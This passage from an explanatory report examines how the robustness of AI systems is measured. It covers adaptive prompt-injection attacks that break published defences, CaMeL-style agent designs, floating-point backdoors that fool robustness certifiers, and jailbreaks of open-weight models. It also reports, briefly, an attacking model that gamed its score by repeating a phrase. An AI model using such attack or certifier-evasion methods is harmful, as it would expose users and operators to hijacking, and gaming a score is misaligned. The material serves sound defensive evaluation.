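If a standard classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs come from attackers, a robust classifier must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Raff and colleagues recognise that a mistake caused by an attacker may cost far more than an ordinary one. If it costs ten times as much, the same calculation lowers the required accuracy to about 86.3%.

The argument works best for a system that outsiders can't reach and have little reason to fool. It is weaker where $p$ can change quickly, because attackers choose profitable targets and may try more often as attacks become cheaper. An agent that browses the web also faces attackers who have never heard of the firm that runs it, since anyone can leave instructions on a page for agents to read. A low $p$ is a reason to expect few attacks, not evidence of robustness, and a firm that relies on it should say so.

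### Measures of effort

Attacks on images are traditionally measured by the size of the change. A single limit can mislead because the attacker may be able to choose between several kinds of change, such as altering every pixel slightly or rotating the picture. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, describes an earlier benchmark of 16 image models and nine kinds of attack. When the attacker could use whichever kind worked best, the models did worse than random guessing.

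Testers of image classifiers can also check an attack by removing the limit on how much it may change a picture. The attacker could then simply replace the picture, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check isn't available for language models, because attackers may already write anything they like and automatic attacks still fail against some models unless people put in a lot of work.

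Testers of language models therefore tend to count queries, but the number depends heavily on the method. Nasr and colleagues describe a well-known gradient-based attack that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a single short piece of text. Their own search often needed fewer than 50 queries. Counts are also hard to compare between people and programs, because a person may think for an hour before sending one message, while a program sends hundreds in that time.

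Money and time are easier to understand but harder to measure. The contest run by Dziemian and colleagues lasted three weeks, had $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, which is less than $5 in prize money per successful attack. That figure excludes the participants' hours, which nobody recorded, and the cost of running the models.

The attacker's skill also matters, and a few skilled people can make a large difference. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked, with small changes, across several scenarios and models. Four of the families each came from a single participant. In automated attacks, skill corresponds to the attacking model's ability. Kurakin and colleagues gave several models up to 150 queries per scenario. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the older Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 24% of scenarios and the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon in 66%.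 Argon succeeded against itself in 13% of scenarios, but the three weaker Gemini models never did, so a developer who had tested Argon only with those models would have reported an attack success rate of zero.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who may try again fails only by failing every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

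$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, this gives the 63% chance over 100 attempts mentioned earlier. The attacker has an even chance of succeeding by the 69th attempt and a 95% chance by about the 300th.

Real tests rarely follow this formula. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent after one, ten and a hundred attempts. VentureBeat reports similar figures for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times. The last column of the table shows the formula's predictions from the one-attempt rate.

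| System | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five office attacks | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |

The predictions are too high, probably because some cases are much harder than others. If four of CAISI's five attacks always worked in the end and the fifth never did, the average would stop at 80% however often the testers tried. With a separate success rate $p_i$ for each of $n$ cases, the correct average is

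$$\bar P_k = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k.$$

If an attacker makes n independent attempts at each request, the share of requests that succeed at least once is expected to be at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the average success rate for a single attempt, and it may be far lower. An average of 1% might mean that one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, in which case 100 attempts at each request still succeed on only 1% of requests. It might also mean that every request works 1% of the time, in which case 100 attempts succeed on about 63% of them. A report that gives only the single-attempt average doesn't distinguish between these cases.

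Both formulas assume that attackers learn nothing from earlier attempts. When attackers do learn, their later attempts are better and success can rise faster than the formulas predict. Kurakin and colleagues measured this learning across scenarios by having Gemini 4 Argon attack Gemini 3.8 Flash. The attacker succeeded in 65% of scenarios without any list of proven strategies, and in 95% when it could save each strategy that worked and use it in later scenarios. Defenders can also make later attempts less likely to succeed, for instance by closing an account after a few suspicious messages, but then the account rules are part of the system and the robustness claim has to include them.

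### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. The alternative is a static test, in which testers run a fixed list of known attacks. Static tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but a developer can train a system on the list, much as a pupil can memorise last year's exam paper. (Some researchers also call an attack adaptive if it merely revises its attempts in the light of the results, without knowing how the defence works.)

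Researchers on image classifiers learned this first. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got round seven of the nine defences they examined. Two years later Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got round thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although their developers had tried to test them adaptively. According to Schwinn and colleagues, later evaluations that exposed flawed defences often used standard attacks that already existed when those defences came out.

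In January 2025, CAISI compared existing attacks on an AI agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with attacks designed specifically for that model. The strongest existing attack in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and testers from the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back, so that the results would not depend on fitting the attacks to the examples used to build them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging settings, although they had not been designed for them.

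In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues applied the same approach to the twelve published defences mentioned earlier. They defined three levels of access: full access to the model, access to its output scores, and access to its final output only. They used four kinds of attack: the gradient-based kind described earlier, reinforcement learning, search, and attacks by people. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model receives a score for each attempt, and training adjusts its weights to favour what scored well. In search, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to beat it, and they checked the successes by hand. The manual check mattered because one attacking model had learned to get high scores by repeating a phrase, which revealed nothing about the defence.

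Seven of the defences protect agents in AgentDojo and can be added to different models. The table shows results for an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios. The last column includes only scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 |
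| Spotlighting | Marks off the user's text from outside material | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside material | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Second run with a hidden dummy request | 0% | 89% | 20 |

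The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore hidden instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search raised it to 96%. The jailbreak defences RPO and Circuit Breakers failed 98% and 100% of the time. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed every time, as did Data Sentinel.

A static test may reveal little about a defence. The fixed attack never succeeded against a different model, GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so the test could not show whether any defence worked. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model and between 47% and 81% of the time against the defended versions.

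Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant beat each challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the participants together succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could each make a fresh start, while the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

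The contest's success rates per attempt can also mislead. In one challenge, about 29% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 44% succeeded when Spotlighting protected it. The defence is unlikely to have helped the attackers that much. Different people worked on the two versions for different lengths of time, and some may have submitted the same successful idea repeatedly.

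### Is unlimited effort a fair assumption?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they want to find out whether each defence works, not how much computing it takes to break. A developer might object that no real attacker would use so much computing power against a shopping assistant, so a defence that fails under these conditions may still be good enough. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may rely on the amount of computing an attack requires, as encryption does, but breaking good encryption takes more computing than anyone has. They don't think a defence deserves similar credit if a cluster of rented processors can break it in a day.

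Their own figures support a stronger reply. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches needed no more than 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. It is plausible that an attacker can make 50 queries, but more doubtful that the attacker gets feedback, because someone who plants hidden text usually doesn't, as noted earlier. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that their contest was similarly more generous to attackers than real life, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

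The objection is stronger when a system resists low-effort attacks and gives way only slowly as effort increases, as some 2026 models do. Kurakin and colleagues write that human attacks from the contest platform now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. With the defences that Google puts around the model turned off, their own automatic attacker, a group of 16 cooperating agents, hijacked Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within 320. Calling such a model either "robust" or "broken" would be misleading. A claim that names the attacking model and gives its success rate at several levels of effort is much more useful, and customers can compare it with the attackers they expect.

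Static tests now reveal very little about how robust a chatbot is. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) made about 50,000 attempts with fixed attack templates against each of several leading models, and at most 0.2% succeeded. Nearly all of its confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that rewrote the request after each refusal, usually within one or two rewrites.

Developers have begun to use adaptive attackers themselves. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that OpenAI trained by having attacker and defender improve against each other, and then used to harden GPT-5.6. This attacker was trained less on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content, so resistance to it is weaker evidence of robustness in those areas. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) states unusually clearly what its attacker knows and can do. The attacker knows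 how the defence decides, including its prompts and rules, and receives feedback, but has no access to the defence's weights and can alter only a pop-up and the pages the attacker controls.

The defences that have done best in such tests work outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that tried for hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The attacker's goal favoured this defence, because a program can look for a known secret far more easily than it can recognise harmful advice.

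Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defences, which fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside material. Their attack was bound to fail against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios, though such defences suit only some tasks. Narisetty and colleagues tested a defence called Progent, which checks every action an agent proposes against a set of rules. On a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack that the researchers wrote by hand succeeded 2.6% of the time. Because it did worse than the fixed attacks, it was probably not a strong attack. Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small data point and leave stronger, optimised attacks for later work.

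## What does a mathematical proof of robustness leave to assumption?

A mathematical proof of robustness covers every input in a stated set, so a better attack cannot overturn it the way it can overturn a test result. For a classifier, researchers call a proof that the model's output is the same for every input in the set a certificate. People who rely on a certificate still have to assume that attackers will use only inputs in the set and that the system they run is the one the proof describes.

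### The verification problem

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph $x^*$ "cat". Let $f(x)$ be the score it gives "cat" for an input $x$, minus the highest score it gives any other label. The label stays "cat" as long as $f(x)$ is positive. The permitted inputs are those within a distance $\epsilon$ of the photograph,

$$D=\{x:\ \|x-x^*\|\le\epsilon\},$$

and the verification problem is to prove that $f(x)>0$ for every $x$ in $D$.

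A verifier is a program that attempts this proof and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if the statement is true whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the statement is true. Neither property is of much use alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. Even an ordinary attack is a complete verifier if it returns "true" whenever it fails to find an adversarial example, but it isn't sound.

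Soundness matters more for security than completeness, because an unsound verifier can approve a model that an attacker can fool, while an incomplete one only fails to approve some robust models. For common kinds of network, no known method with both properties is fast in every case, because the problem is NP-complete.

### A small case

Take a "network" with two inputs, $f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1-x_2+1$. At the point $(1,1)$ its value is 2, and the attacker wants to make it negative. If the attacker may change each input by up to $\epsilon$, the most damaging choice is to lower $x_1$ and raise $x_2$ as far as possible, which gives

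$$2(1-\epsilon)-(1+\epsilon)+1=2-3\epsilon.$$

This is positive for every $\epsilon$ below 2/3. With a limit of 0.6, for example, the value never falls below 0.2, however the attacker chooses the changes.

Suppose an attacker leaves $x_2$ unchanged and lowers $x_1$ from 1 to −0.1. The value becomes −0.2, so its sign flips. The proof is still correct because the permitted set excludes a change of 1.1, but it doesn't help anyone whose attackers can make such a change.

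The certified set also depends on how one measures distance. If the limit applies to the straight-line distance from $(1,1)$ rather than to each input separately, the minimum is $2-\sqrt5\,\epsilon$, which stays positive for $\epsilon$ up to about 0.89. This threshold is higher than the 2/3 for separate limits, but neither certified set contains the other. Separate limits give a square whose corners lie outside the circle given by the straight-line limit, and the circle extends past the square's sides.

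Real networks have far too many parts to find the minimum by inspection. Many verifiers instead work through the calculation step by step, keeping a lower and upper bound on each intermediate result. Suppose a verifier computes the same $f$ as the sum of $a=3x_1-x_2$ and $b=1-x_1$. The lowest possible $a$ is $2-4\epsilon$ and the lowest possible $b$ is $-\epsilon$, so the verifier concludes that $f$ is at least $2-5\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.5$ this bound is −0.5 and the verifier returns "unknown", although the true minimum is 0.5. The bound is too pessimistic because $a$ is lowest when $x_1$ is small and $b$ is lowest when $x_1$ is large, and $x_1$ can't be both. The method is still sound, since the true minimum is never below the bound. But the pessimism builds up from layer to layer, which is one reason why proofs often give a lower bound well below a network's true robust accuracy.

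### Randomised smoothing

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) lists randomised smoothing among the prominent ways to certify a model's outputs. This method builds a new classifier around the network without analysing the network's insides. The new classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on each copy to get a label, and returns the most common label. The noise for each number in the picture is drawn separately from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

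Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The new classifier's label cannot change for any picture within straight-line distance

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. If $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and $R$ is about 0.64.

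The formula works because moving the picture slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The most fragile network possible, for a given $p_A$, separates the two labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For that network, a change of size $d$ lowers the probability of the original label from $p_A$ to

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma\bigr).$$

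In the example, a change of 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, at which point the runner-up is equally likely. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, implies that the probability cannot fall faster than this for any other network.

The certificate covers only changes that are small in straight-line distance. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, brightening all of them by one step moves the picture by $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255$, or about 1.52. Nobody would notice the difference, yet it is more than twice the certified distance of 0.64.

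The certificate also assumes that the firm runs the smoothed classifier with the stated noise. That classifier labels thousands of noisy copies of every picture and takes a vote, which takes thousands of times as much computation as labelling the picture once. A firm that skips the voting to save money is running the original network, for which it has no certificate.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it from samples. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, a tester can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.933. Bounding $p_B$ by $1-p_A$ then gives a distance of about 0.75 when $\sigma=0.5$. If 100,000 copies do, the distance rises to about 1.91. At this confidence level, unlucky samples may make up to one certificate in a thousand wrong, on average.

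A system that certifies pictures as they arrive can't tell whether an attacker has already altered them. An alteration smaller than $R$ can't have changed the label, because the original lies within the certified distance $R$ of the altered picture. But the label may still be wrong. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, applied another kind of certificate to a particle-physics classifier that was right in 71.91% of test cases. Leaving rounding errors aside, the method certified 82.88% of the cases, but only 62.69% were both certified and right. About a fifth of the cases were therefore certified but wrong, and for these the certificate guaranteed that a small change to the input would leave the wrong answer in place.

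### The network in the proof and the network in the computer

Nearly all these proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. But computers run the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds to a fixed number of digits. Szász and colleagues call the first version the theoretical network and the second the deployed network, and they show that a proof about the theoretical network may not hold for the deployed one.

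In one of their examples, a computer using single precision, a common 32-bit format, cannot store $2^{24}+1$ exactly and rounds it to $2^{24}$. The sum $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ is therefore 0 in single precision, but it is 1 in double precision, a 64-bit format. Another example shows that the order of the steps also matters. In double precision, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0, but $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1. Computers that split a long sum among many processors may add the terms in a different order on every run, so a deployed network can have several possible outputs for one input. A certificate for the deployed network would have to cover all of them.

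Many verifiers account for rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove that this guarantees a range containing the exact real-number answer, but not one containing every answer the deployed network may give. Their proof needs only addition. Suppose a neuron sums 512 ones, $2^{53}$ and $-2^{53}$. A verifier that adds the numbers in that order never has to round, and concludes that the result is exactly 512. A computer that starts with $2^{53}$, then adds the ones, loses each 1 to rounding and returns 0 after subtracting $2^{53}$.

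They prove that when the terms may be added in any order, some list of numbers will defeat a verifier that follows one particular order. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't solve the problem. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. But if the order is fixed and known, a verifier can produce sound bounds by following the same order with the same rounding.

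To test existing verifiers, the researchers modified a classifier of handwritten digits. They added a neuron that detects the precision or the order of addition, and connected it to a hidden mechanism that makes the network mislabel digits. The modified network labeled 98.11% of digits correctly under ordinary conditions and 0.11% when conditions triggered the mechanism. One version showed the same drop on the same software and graphics processor when it received pictures one at a time instead of ten at a time. The table shows how often the triggers worked, and how many of ten verifier set-ups detected them on the first 100 test digits.

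| What the hidden neuron detects | Computing set-ups that activated it | Verifier set-ups that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the third row to luck, since their proofs show that those verifiers are not guaranteed to cover every order. One of the ten set-ups used the program that produced the "exact" robust accuracies Tjeng and colleagues reported for their digit classifiers. Those accuracies are exact for the theoretical networks.

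These results assume an attacker who controls the network's weights and knows a good deal about the computer that will run it. A firm can probably rule that attacker out if it trains its own classifier, but if it downloads one with a certificate attached, it has to trust the supplier. Nothing set off the hardest trigger in the eight set-ups tested, so it shows a gap in the verifiers rather than a working attack. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order a complicated computing environment might use, so a verifier should be ready for all of them. They don't offer such a verifier, and they expect any practical one to need strong assumptions about the environment. A certificate that relies on those assumptions might apply to only one chip, one software library and one batch size.

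### Certifiers that allow for rounding

A certificate can also be false because of a mistake in the program that issues it. Tobler and colleagues examined a published certifier that calculates a Lipschitz constant $L$ for each pair of labels, which limits how fast the lead of one label over the other can change. Changing a picture by a distance $d$ changes that lead by at most $Ld$, so the certifier approves a label if its lead over every rival is more than $L\epsilon$. The check takes only milliseconds because the program calculates the constants once for the whole network.

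Tobler and colleagues took a digit classifier with no special robustness and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This barely affects the true value of $L$, but a bug made the certifier calculate a far smaller one. It then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test digits were correctly labelled and certified up to a distance of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the digits. They then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a formal specification, and used exact fractions so that the certifier itself would never round.

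The network being certified still rounds its calculations, and Murray, a co-author, later tested whether this could make the new certifier's answers false. He found false certificates for all three networks he tried, even though the method overestimates $L$, which leaves some room for error. These certificates involved distances between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, far too small to be of practical interest. He found none when he searched around ordinary test images at the usual distances.

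The result changed when Murray assumed an attacker who could edit the weights. He added a million to the output of every neuron in one layer and had the next layer cancel it out. This would have almost no effect in exact arithmetic, but when the computer rounds, adding the million removes the last digits of the original output and subtracting it doesn't restore them. The edited digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network labelled differently, so the certificates were false. A similarly edited classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, had 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. The search could have missed other false certificates.

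His remedy is to demand a larger lead. If $\hat m$ is the winning label's lead over a rival as the computer actually calculates it, the new certifier approves the label only if

$$\hat m > L\epsilon + E_{\text{ctr}} + E_{\text{ball}}$$

for every rival. $E_{\text{ctr}}$ is a limit on the rounding error for the picture itself and $E_{\text{ball}}$ a limit on the error for any picture within $\epsilon$ of it. The certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false.

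Fewer inputs pass because of the extra margin. The next table gives the share of test cases that were both correctly labelled and certified. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in a more precise format before deployment and measured its rounding errors, which let him use smaller limits.

| Data | Ignoring rounding | With worst-case limits | With measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
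| Pictures of clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Particle physics | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is small except for the photographs. A network of the same design lost little when Murray trained it to read handwritten characters, so network size isn't the cause. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input values, which for the photographs are very large compared with the permitted change.

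Other methods either lose more when they allow for rounding or solve fewer problems. Murray compared his certifier with an existing tool, GPUPoly. On the photographs, GPUPoly's figure fell from 41.26% to 3.00% when it had to allow for 32-bit rounding, even though he counted the rounding leniently. He also describes work from 2025 by Manino and colleagues, who translate a network into ordinary program code and run general program-checking tools on it. The tools solve few of their test problems, which go up to 170,000 parameters.

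Murray's certificates also depend on assumptions. They cover networks with simple, fully connected layers whose arithmetic follows the standard rounding rules. TensorFlow departs from those rules by replacing the smallest numbers with zero, so he ran his networks with other code. A computer has checked his mathematics, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has proved correct. With 16-bit numbers, neither his certifier nor GPUPoly certified anything. Large language models usually run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so these methods are far from covering them.

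### Agents that keep instructions apart from data

There is no agreed set $D$ of permitted changes for language models, so some designers of AI agents try to guarantee something narrower. They accept that hidden instructions may fool the model, and they restrict what the rest of the system will do if that happens.

The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes its parts. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps of the task. A second, "quarantined" model extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags every value with its source and who may see it, and checks these tags against a set of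 rules before each tool call.

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant to pay her plumber's latest invoice. The planning model writes a three-step program: find the plumber's latest email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. If the email contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's bank statements to a stranger, it may well fool the quarantined model, but the program has no step for sending statements and the email can't add one.

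The email can still supply a false account number. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, because the program is meant to pay the number in the email. The tags may prevent it, since they mark the number as coming from an email and a rule could require the customer to confirm any payment to a number from that source. Without such a rule, the money goes to the fraudster even though the design's guarantee holds. The quarantined model may also return a false summary of a document, and rules about tools don't protect a user who only wanted a summary.

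According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed about as many tasks as before. Unlike the filters and trained defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on how well either model resists hidden instructions, so a better attack on the quarantined model gains the attacker little.

It does depend on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, a language whose features, such as the way errors interrupt a program, make programs hard to analyse in advance. If a step fails only when an email contains a certain word, anyone who can see the failure learns that the email contains that word, even though no tagged value has reached them. The paper concludes that these features prevent strong guarantees about where information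 can flow.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. If a user pastes a stranger's message into the request, the stranger's text reaches the planning model. Systems made of several agents have a similar problem, because one agent may write the request that another receives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attack that starts with text in a database and spreads from one agent to the next. CaMeL protects agents that receive this text as tool output, because it treats all tool output as untrusted. An agent that received the same text as its task would treat it as trusted.

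### Proofs about ordinary software

CaMeL's interpreter and the code that opens an agent's email attachments are both conventional programs. Mathematicians and engineers have known for decades how to prove properties of such programs, but the work used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs share.

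The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library many varied inputs and watch for crashes. Anthropic turned the outcome each test looks for into a statement about every input up to a set size, then Claude wrote a proof of each statement and a small program verified it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proof for each of 239 test programs shows that any input under 64 MB leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. People can leave those lines to the checking program, but someone still has to read the statement that each proof establishes.

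That statement assumes a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's caveat that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", which are other families of processor. People also tend to use a different version of the basic C library that the programs rely on. For example, the routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the version from the proofs and 316 in a common version for x86. Claude also had to repair bugs in some of the libraries before it could complete a proof, so anyone still using the old code has no guarantee.

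Other teams have chosen different processors. Leip describes a proof for a program on x86. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project, proved properties of the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app, as compiled for ARM processors.

| Proof | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB | The models of RISC-V and Linux are right; one thread; a fixed memory budget |
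| Leip | Every run that gets past start-up ends in a specified way | One particular processor; the system never refuses a request for memory; nothing outside interferes with the program |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | The code has the secrecy and authentication properties of Signal's protocol | About 26,000 lines of specification and processor model are right |

The Signal proofs in the last row are about 6.5 million lines long, but people who accept the checker need to trust only the 26,000 lines on which the proofs rest. An error in those lines could make the guarantee worthless without invalidating any proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. For example, a program that discarded every file and then exited normally would satisfy the property that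 Claude proved for the 123 libraries.

The property also has little to do with prompt injection. If a job applicant hides instructions in a CV, a proof about the code that opens the file can show that the file won't crash the program or corrupt its memory. But the code will still pass the hidden instructions to the language model, because it is meant to pass on the file's text.

### What testing cannot reach

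The number of possible files under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing can cover only a negligible fraction of them. Fuzz tests had run on these libraries before the project began, and OpenNET reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs the tests had missed. One bug, in a widely used library for reading structured text, let certain inputs write past the end of their allotted memory. Testers can miss a bug like this for years because only a few unusual inputs trigger it, but anyone trying to prove that no input can trigger it will get stuck at the faulty line.

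A proof also holds against attackers who improve. The automated attackers of 2026 still can't fool the networks that Tjeng and colleagues studied in 2017 by altering a certified digit within the pixel limit.

When an attack succeeds against a system with a valid proof, at least one of the proof's assumptions must be false. With a certified classifier, the attacker may have changed the picture by more than $\epsilon$, the computer may have rounded differently from the model in the proof, or the certifier may have a bug. An investigator can check each of these in turn. If the system had only passed tests, the testers probably didn't try hard enough, and knowing that doesn't help an investigator find what else they missed.

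## What changes when model weights or comparable models become available?

A developer who runs a model on its own servers can filter each request and reply, close suspicious accounts, and patch the system for every user at once. Robustness claims about such a system assume that attackers have to use that system. That assumption fails when the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. A comparable model from another developer gives attackers no new access to the original system, but they may no longer need it.

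### Published weights, stolen weights and rival models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it privately, inspect its internals and change it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that moderation, monitoring and access controls then no longer apply. The only safeguards left are those trained into the weights.

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, is a recent example. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for safety reasons, added software to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. People who run the model on their own computers can leave out the screening and monitoring. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*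 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) also found the model dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* reports that, with $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users.

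Someone who steals a model's weights has the same technical access as someone who downloads published weights. Everyone else still has to use the developer's service, unless they receive a copy. The developer may not notice the theft, and may keep making robustness claims that depend on the weights being secret.

The table shows what happens to each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Published weights | Stolen weights | Comparable model released elsewhere |
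|---|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Nobody needs an account | The thief needs no account | Still work, but banned users can switch models |
| Outside filters | Users can leave them out | The thief can leave them out | Still work on the original system |
| Monitoring | The developer doesn't see private use | The developer doesn't see the thief's use | Covers only what attackers still send to the original system |
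| Patches | Help only people who choose to install them | Don't reach the stolen copy | Fix only the original system |
| Refusal training | Lasts until somebody gets round it or removes it | Lasts until the thief gets round it or removes it | Unchanged in the original; the other model has its own |

### Attacks that transfer

An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was developed on. Attacks developed on a substitute model often transfer.

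A short calculation shows why this can work at all. Suppose an attacker may move a picture by a small straight-line distance $\epsilon$, and moves it in the direction that raises the loss of a substitute model fastest. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target model's loss and $\alpha$ the angle between the two models' gradients. The target's loss then rises by about

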